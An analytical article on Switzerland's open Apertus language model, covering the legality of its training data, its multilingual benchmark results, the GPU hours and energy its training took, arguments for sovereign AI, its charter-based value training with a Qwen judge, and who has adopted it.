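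Whether training on web text is lawful in Switzerland is a separate question, and the team's legal basis is a paper by two of its advisers from the law firm Vischer, Rosenthal and Veraldi (2025), in *Das Training von KI-Sprachmodellen mit fremden Inhalten und Daten aus rechtlicher Sicht*. They did the analysis in connection with an ETH AI Center project, so theirs is not an outside opinion. In a summary, VISCHER's *AI training* (2025), they give three reasons why training on publicly accessible text is allowed:

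- Copyright covers uses that let people enjoy a work, and nobody reads a book by training a model on it.
- Even if training does count as a use, Swiss law has an exception for scientific research, which includes commercial research.
- Authors who publish online without any protection may have implicitly agreed. The lawyers consider this the weakest of the three, since an author can simply object.

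The research exception requires lawful access to the text and does not cover computer programs. But Switzerland, unlike the EU, gives authors no right to opt out of the exception, so on this view a ban in robots.txt does not usually make training illegal. The Apertus team thus gave up text its lawyers thought it could use, which is its best answer to publishers who accuse AI developers of taking whatever they can.

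Swiss lawyers disagree about whether training infringes copyright. According to Baker McKenzie, some share Rosenthal and Veraldi's view, while others hold that training infringes copyright if it involves copying the works. Chambers' *Trade Marks & Copyright 2025* (2025) reports that legal scholars think training on protected content can be an infringement. It adds that Swiss courts have left many core copyright questions open and pay particular attention to German judgments.

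Aera's *AI Training Meets Copyright Law* (2026) describes one such judgment, in which a Munich court ruled in November 2025 that OpenAI's models had unlawfully used song lyrics by nine German authors. GEMA, the society that collects their royalties, had argued that the models memorised and reproduced the words. Swiss courts do not have to follow the ruling, but it makes the Goldfish results more important, and the method looks weakest on lyrics. In early 2025 Rosenthal and Veraldi argued that even memorisation was no legal obstacle to training. Rosenthal was more cautious in his October 2025 slides for Lib4RI, a research library, describing training as permissible in principle provided the works do not appear in the output.

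The two lawyers see fewer problems with data protection. They argue that a model usually retains personal details only if they appear very often, as with a politician's birthday, and that there is normally a public interest in such details. Everything else, they say, becomes general knowledge about language and the world. This argument also depends on how little the model memorises, but the team's planted passages came from books, not personal records.

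Article 53 of the EU AI Act requires the makers of general-purpose models to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including its opt-outs. According to VISCHER, the EU meant this to bind foreign developers too but drafted it carelessly, because EU copyright law does not apply to training in Switzerland. Hernández-Cano and colleagues did not rely on this argument and designed the filters so that the model would comply with the Act's rules on data.

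They may still not have done enough to respect opt-outs. EU law lets authors reserve their rights "in an appropriate manner" without saying exactly what that is. In *Copyright Infringement by Large Language Models in the EU*, Scharrenberg and Sun (2025) note that authors use robots.txt, tags in web pages and ordinary terms of service, and that no common standard covers them all. They conclude that developers can only make a best effort to respect opt-outs, which an auditor cannot fully verify. They also warn that a low overlap score does not prove that a text is legally different from its source.

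In the grid on his slides, Schlag nonetheless gives Apertus a tick for compliance with Article 53 and every other model a cross. The tick is the team's own assessment. In June 2026 the project's website, *Fully Open Foundation Model for Sovereign AI*, still advertised Apertus as "Compliant at Scale" and "built to meet EU AI Act requirements". By November the Swiss AI Initiative had switched to wording that is easier to defend, changing the heading to "Responsible at Scale" and dropping the mention of the Act.

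Swiss law may change. The Swiss Federal Chancellery tells government staff that whether copyright covers AI training is "still being debated". A motion by Petra Gössi, a member of the upper house, would settle the matter in favour of authors. The Swiss Federal Institute of Intellectual Property's *Copyright issues relating to the training and use of artificial intelligence* explains that the motion would have the law state clearly that developers need licences for training. Schellenberg Wittmer's *Swiss Council backs stronger IP protection* reported support for the motion in parliament. A strict version would be a serious problem for future versions of Apertus, because the team uses material unless its owners object, and a licensing law would require their permission first.

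### From "fluency" to "capability"

The editors of the July release replaced "fluency" with "capability", explaining that the team had trained the model on data from over 1,000 languages and that it was stronger in many languages that other AI systems neglect. Even "capability" is more than the training data can prove. The team's published figures are counts of different things.

| Number of languages | What it counts |
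|---|---|
| Over 1,000 | Languages in which the July release claimed "capability" |
| Over 1,500 | Languages in the training text, according to the same release |
| 1,811 | Languages in the pretraining text, according to the technical report |
| 149 | Languages in the later training that teaches the model to follow instructions |
| 94 | Languages in the team's own tests |
| "Dozens" | Languages in which Apertus can hold a conversation, according to Schlag's slides |

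The last figure is the closest to what most people mean by speaking a language.

About 40% of the pretraining text was in languages other than English. But the team kept each language's share roughly as it is on the web, so most of the 1,811 languages got very little text. For languages outside the 20 largest, it used a random third of the available text in the main stages of training and a random tenth in the last two stages.

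The team's tests of Apertus 1.0 show some benefit from this breadth. In HellaSwag, a model must pick the most sensible ending to a short description, and INCLUDE consists of questions about local and cultural knowledge. Scores are percentages.

| Test | Apertus 70B | OLMo 2 32B | EuroLLM 22B | Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag, English | 78.1 | 86.0 | 73.0 | 70.1 | 68.8 |
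| HellaSwag, 31 languages | 55.3 | 53.0 | 48.1 | 53.8 | 51.5 |
| INCLUDE, 44 languages | 58.2 | 52.9 | 53.7 | 71.9 | 70.0 |
| INCLUDE V2, 45 more languages | 41.6 | 39.5 | 36.0 | 45.8 | 42.2 |

On the multilingual version of HellaSwag, Apertus had the highest score of the 20 models the team compared. On INCLUDE it scored well below Llama and Qwen, but on the 45 additional languages it nearly matched Qwen, partly because every model did badly there, on questions where guessing gives about 25%. Apertus also scored 23 points lower on HellaSwag in the other languages than in English, far short of the aim Schlag described in June 2025 of equal performance in every language.

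Romansh, the smallest of Switzerland's four national languages, is a favourable case because the team wrote special training examples for it. Hernández-Cano and colleagues tested translation between German and six written forms of Romansh, using BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for how closely a translation matches a human one. Apertus 70B scored 44.7 and Llama 3.3 scored 35.6 when translating Rumantsch Grischun, the standard form, into German. Apertus scored higher than Llama in all six forms, but it was much better at translating from Romansh than into it. When translating German into Sutsilvan, a regional form, it scored only 8.2, against 6.6 for Llama. Most of the 1,811 languages had neither special training examples nor a test.

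## Twenty million GPU hours and the argument for sovereign AI

The Swiss team trained its model on the Alps supercomputer, which the universities cited in their case for the project. In the July 2025 release, which EPFL AI Center also published, they wrote that the Swiss AI Initiative had access to "over 20 million yearly GPU hours" on Alps. That figure covered the whole programme, and the language model used only part of it.

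According to the EPFL AI Center's launch announcement, the initiative planned to use ten million GPU hours in its first 12 months. This older figure also covers the whole programme.

| | GPU hours | Equivalent in chips running all year | Share of Alps's yearly capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 12 months of the initiative | 10 million | 1,142 | 11% |
| Yearly access as of July 2025 | 20 million | 2,283 | 21% |
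| Main training run of Apertus 70B | 6 million | 685 | 6% |
| The same run with realistic interruptions | 8.8 million | 1,010 | 9% |
| All 10,752 Grace Hopper chips | 94 million | 10,752 | 100% |

The last row is theoretical, since no supercomputer runs for a year without stopping.

### Who gets the hours

The initiative shares Alps with many other users. In Computer Weekly's *The story behind Alps, Europe’s second largest computer*, CSCS director Thomas Schulthess said his centre divides the machine into partitions, each with software suited to its users. MeteoSwiss, the national weather service, runs its forecasts in one, and physicists analyse data from CERN's particle collider in another. Taxpayers fund most of Alps, so companies may join research projects there but cannot use it for commercial work.

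New supercomputers usually take years to fill up. In Netzwoche's *Wie das CSCS und Apertus die KI-Zukunft der Schweiz sichern* (2026), Schulthess said that Alps was full almost from the first day because of the AI boom, and the training of Apertus in particular. Hours used for Apertus are therefore unavailable to other projects.

Researchers apply for the initiative's hours through calls for proposals. Large grants last a year and are for projects that need more than 500,000 GPU hours, or about 57 chips running all year. Small grants last six months, and researchers can apply for them at any time. The EPFL AI Center puts the total for these calls at 10 to 20 million hours a year in both 2025 and 2026.

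For the second large call, in 2025, the main applicant needed a permanent or tenure-track post at ETH Zurich, EPFL or one of their four sister institutes, though partners elsewhere could share the computing time. The EPFL AI Center listed criteria such as open science, legal compliance and benefit to society. Successful projects could also receive up to a million francs each, from a total of two million. For 2026, the Swiss AI Initiative offered at most 200,000 francs, and only in exceptional cases. Winners now mainly receive computing time, along with help from the initiative's engineers.

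If the calls really gave out 20 million hours a year, almost none of the July figure would be left for Apertus. The team probably got its hours outside the calls, since the EPFL AI Center says the calls add to the initiative's core research, and Hernández-Cano and colleagues credit a grant from CSCS. Either way, the main run of the 70B model used as much computing time as twelve large grants of the minimum size. Oleg Lavrovsky, who leads the Apertus user community, acknowledged to Ibrahim that people disagree about how the initiative divides these resources.

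### What the 70B model cost to train

The figure of 6 million hours is consistent with the training speed. When the team used 4,096 chips at once, each chip processed 723 tokens per second. At that speed, processing 15 trillion tokens would take one chip 5.8 million hours, or 4,096 chips 59 days.

In practice, training took months because equipment on this scale keeps breaking down. The team expected a failure every few hours and saved a copy of the model every 250 training steps, or about every 24 minutes at full speed, so that a crash would lose only the work since the last copy. CSCS kept spare machines to replace broken ones. Training speed also varied widely at first, until engineers moved the data to faster storage and switched off a faulty feature in NVIDIA's driver, the software that controls the chips.

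Hernández-Cano and colleagues call 6 million hours an underestimate because it leaves out failures, downtime and the slow start. They think 90 days on 4,096 chips, or 8.8 million hours, is realistic with everything set up properly. This fits the three months in Schlag's slides and is the better guide to the computing time such a model needs. Neither figure includes the 8B version or the team's earlier experiments.

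The team's estimate of 5 gigawatt-hours of electricity also assumes the 90-day run, with each chip drawing 560 watts. For 6 million GPU hours, it would be 3.4 gigawatt-hours. The estimate covers the chips but not storage or cooling. Five gigawatt-hours would supply about 1,100 homes for a year, at 4,500 kilowatt-hours each. CSCS runs on hydropower and cools its machines with water that it draws from Lake Lugano and then returns.

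The run took about 6.74 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, below the 10²⁵ threshold above which the EU AI Act presumes that a model poses a systemic risk. Meta reported 3.8 × 10²⁵ for its largest Llama 3.1 model in 2024, more than five times as many. The companies behind today's leading models do not publish their totals, but outside estimates for the biggest runs of 2025 exceed 10²⁶, more than 14 times the Swiss figure. At the speed Apertus reached, a run of 10²⁶ operations would occupy all of Alps for about eleven months. The launch announcement had promised Swiss scientists computing power of a kind "only available to the world's biggest tech companies". Alps is very large for a public research machine, but those companies now use far more computing power than it can provide.

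This limits what the team can do next. With the same design and amount of training text, an Apertus 2.0 ten times the size of the first version would take 60 to 90 million GPU hours to train, or at least three years of the initiative's entire budget. Schlag promises the "same deployment costs" for the larger model, which suggests a design that uses only part of the network for each token. That would also greatly reduce the GPU hours needed for training.

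### Largest by what measure?

In July 2025 the universities also called the initiative the world's largest open science and open source effort on AI foundation models (large models that others can adapt), but did not say how they had measured this. The same sentence mentions the 800 researchers and 20 million GPU hours. BigScience, the project behind BLOOM, had more than 1,000 participants, so the initiative was not the largest by headcount. The claim is more plausible for computing time, since few academic programmes have 20 million hours a year to allocate. But dozens of unrelated projects share those hours, and the figure counts hours available rather than hours used. Readers could easily mistake the claim for a description of the language model, which had 102 people and less than half of one year's hours.

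### From sovereign computers to sovereign models

Sovereign AI is AI that a country or organisation can build, inspect and run without a foreign provider's permission. The Swiss AI Initiative argued for sovereignty from the start, though at first the argument was mostly about computers. At the initiative's launch, Christian Wolfrum, ETH Zurich's vice president for research, said that scientists had to lead in AI rather than leave it to a few multinationals, or Switzerland could not guarantee its digital sovereignty. In the July 2025 release, the word "sovereign" appeared only in the part about the Alps supercomputer. Schlag's statement was about trust, research and regulation.

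Schlag made the fuller argument in two talks in spring 2026. In April, he said that AI would become critical to the economy and daily life, and that dependence on a handful of foreign providers was a strategic risk. In May he called AI "critical infrastructure, on par with power and networks". In both talks he warned that whoever runs a model sees everything people type into it, and that whoever trains it decides its values and what it refuses to do. He concluded that Switzerland must be able to build, evaluate and run these systems "on our own terms".

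Protecting private data is a good reason to run models on Swiss servers, but it does not require a Swiss model. Running a foreign open-weight model such as Qwen on those servers keeps users' questions just as private and costs far less than training a model. Choosing Apertus does not guarantee privacy either. Schlag's slides list Amazon and Microsoft among the cloud companies that offer it, and customers who use it there still send their questions to an American provider.

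The concern about values is a better argument for training a model from scratch. Users can retrain a foreign model to change its answers, but they still build on choices they cannot fully inspect and may not notice. They also depend on its maker to keep publishing new versions. If Alibaba stopped, existing copies of Qwen would still work but would gradually fall behind, and a country that had never trained a large model would have to learn how.

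Apertus is useful insurance against this even if Qwen is better today. Engineers at CSCS and researchers at both universities now know how to run a training job on thousands of chips, and "teach the next generation" is one of the reasons Schlag gives for building a Swiss model. But Apertus will be less useful as insurance if it stays far behind, because Switzerland will still depend on foreign models for work that needs strong programming or reasoning.

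### "Sovereign" but not "autonomous"

Alps itself depends on American companies. NVIDIA designs its main chips and Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE) built the machine. According to PSI's *Merlin-7*, an article from the Paul Scherrer Institute, shortages pushed NVIDIA's prices to twice what CSCS had agreed three years earlier. CSCS had ordered before the increase, but it may not avoid one with its next machine. Governments can also restrict supply. In January 2025 the Biden administration published export rules that would have limited how many advanced AI chips Switzerland could buy. The Trump administration dropped them in May, just before companies had to comply.

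The dependence extends to software. While training Apertus, the team found that the operating system sometimes filled chip memory that the model needed. The engineers worked around the problem, but a full solution required a new driver. AMD supplies some of Alps's other chips, which gives CSCS an alternative to NVIDIA, but AMD is also an American company.

Schulthess accepts this. He told Netzwoche that a country can be digitally sovereign but not autonomous. His slides, *Sovereign AI and Data* (Schulthess, 2026), list four parts of sovereign AI: control over data centres, hardware and software; data handling that follows local law; the ability to train local models; and the authority to operate and govern the systems. None of these requires Switzerland to make its own chips. On this view, CSCS is sovereign because it owns Alps and decides who uses it, though it could not build a replacement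 alone.

This definition is sensible because hardly any country could meet a stricter one. But meeting it protects Switzerland only as long as the current machine lasts, since CSCS will then depend again on a supplier to sell it chips.

Software is easier to replace. In the same slides, Schulthess wrote that HPE "continues to struggle" with the software that manages Alps and that CSCS had been working around its design flaws since 2020. CSCS is developing an open-source alternative, OpenCHAMI, with laboratories in the United States and Britain and with HPE itself. It plans to move Alps to OpenCHAMI in 2027.

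Future Swiss models may not run in Switzerland. In Swissinfo's *Swiss supercomputing chief advocates overseas relocation of data centre*, Schulthess argued for moving computing capacity abroad and reserving local resources for innovative pilot projects. The July 2025 release had already described a plan to build much larger machines with other countries, in places with plenty of hydropower and cooling. CSCS already belongs to the consortium behind LUMI, a supercomputer in Finland. Sharing a machine with other public institutions is safer than renting one from a company, but Switzerland would give up some of the control on Schulthess's list. In ICTjournal's *Sabine Süsstrunk, Conseil suisse de la science et EPFL* (2026), Süsstrunk, president of the Swiss Science Council, raised a different complaint, that the country's AI infrastructure is too fragmented.

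### Who decided Apertus's values?

If whoever trains a model decides its values, the Apertus team decided those of Apertus. It wrote them down in the Swiss AI Charter, which has 11 articles in just over two pages and draws on Swiss traditions such as neutrality, federalism and consensus. Article 10 requires that people keep final control and that the AI pursue no interests of its own.

Hernández-Cano and colleagues used the charter to train Apertus on controversial topics, meaning those that involve moral, political, social or cultural values. They followed Constitutional AI, an approach the American company Anthropic introduced in 2022. Apertus writes ten answers to each question, and a second model, the judge, reads the charter, the question and each answer and scores the answer from 1 to 9. The final score is weighted by the probability the judge gives each number, so an answer with a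 60% probability on 7 and 40% on 8 gets 7.4. The judge then compares the five best answers in pairs to refine the ranking.

Training turns each answer's rank into a reward. For instance, an answer that does at least as well as eight of the ten gets 0.8. Apertus then becomes more likely to give answers like those near the top and less likely to give answers like those near the bottom.

To score answers on ordinary topics, the team did not use the charter but an existing scoring model built on Meta's Llama. The model's makers had trained it on 26 million comparisons that people and AI had labelled together. Schlag states in his slides that the team used no direct human feedback, which is accurate, but the team did use human feedback indirectly through this model.

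The slides also refer to several judges, which may be true of version 1.5, but the technical report for Apertus 1.0 names only one, Qwen3-32B from the Chinese company Alibaba. This is awkward for an argument about foreign control over values, because a Chinese model's scores determined how the Swiss charter's general phrases were applied in each case, including on political questions. The team tested the judge by having Qwen make good answers progressively worse and then checking whether its scores fell. This shows that Qwen's scores can identify answers that are bad by its own standards, but not that they would match Swiss readers' views on which of two good answers on, say, immigration is more neutral.

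The charter's authority is also weak. The researchers wrote it, then asked 163 Swiss residents whether chatbots should follow each article. About 88% passed a basic attention check. With neutral answers excluded, agreement averaged 97.3% and was lowest, at 92.6%, for the article on not giving licensed professional advice. Hernández-Cano and colleagues took this as evidence that the charter "captures shared Swiss values".

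The survey supports a weaker conclusion. Hardly anyone, in Switzerland or elsewhere, would object to an accurate and polite chatbot. People disagree about how to apply principles and what to do when they conflict, and the survey did not test the charter on actual answers. Respondents who were asked to rank the articles put verified facts and sound reasoning first. They ranked collective decision-making, perhaps the most distinctively Swiss of the 11, among the least important.

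Neither the public nor parliament approved the charter, and the survey of residents only checked a finished draft. Apertus's values come from a small group of academics, much as a commercial model's come from a company's staff. The differences are that Swiss voters have some influence over public universities and that the team has published enough of its process for outsiders to criticise it. The initiative says it plans to let other institutions and the public revise the charter.

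### Who uses Apertus

The canton of Ticino is the best example of the sovereignty argument in practice. It translates administrative documents with a version of Apertus adapted for this, which the Swiss AI Initiative announced in March 2026. It runs the service in-house, so no commercial provider sees the texts. Its migration office benefits most, Ibrahim reported, because it handles personal documents in many languages. A foreign open-weight model on the same servers would protect the documents equally well. Damiano Binaghi, head of deep learning at Ticino's supplier, Artificialy, said "We're not doing charity." The firm could use any model but often prefers Apertus for the four national languages, which is the main reason Ticino's choice is evidence for Apertus.

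On a smaller scale, *Bajour* uses Apertus in its newsroom to prepare local political news and search years of cantonal parliament transcripts, according to the EPFL AI Center. CSCS has also begun offering version 1.5 to Swiss academics as an online service.

The download figures are more impressive but harder to interpret. Schlag's slides give 1.8 million downloads by the end of 2025, over 2.2 million by April 2026 and over 2.7 million by May. Ibrahim reported more than four million in September. But the count rises every time a developer's software fetches a fresh copy for a test, and a thousand people using one copy on a shared server add only one download. Lavrovsky knew of at least 70 deployments outside the project and more than 100 modified versions. He probably missed some, since nobody has to report using an open model, but these numbers are a closer measure of actual use.

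In September 2026 the Swiss company Proton added Apertus 1.5 to Lumo, its privacy-focused chatbot, as an option for tens of millions of users. Anchisi (2026) reported in *Apertus partners with Proton’s Lumo AI assistant* that users can choose to send the researchers anonymous feedback on the model's answers. Schlag called this "a game changer", because commercial developers learn a great deal from their users and the Apertus team had never had such feedback.

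Proton's director of AI, Eamonn Maguire, said that having a European AI was not enough: "It needs to be competitive so that people actually use it." Schlag sets a lower standard for Apertus, which he says is not meant to compete with the leading commercial models. Lumo's users can choose whether to use Apertus, so the number who keep using it would be much better evidence of demand than four million downloads.
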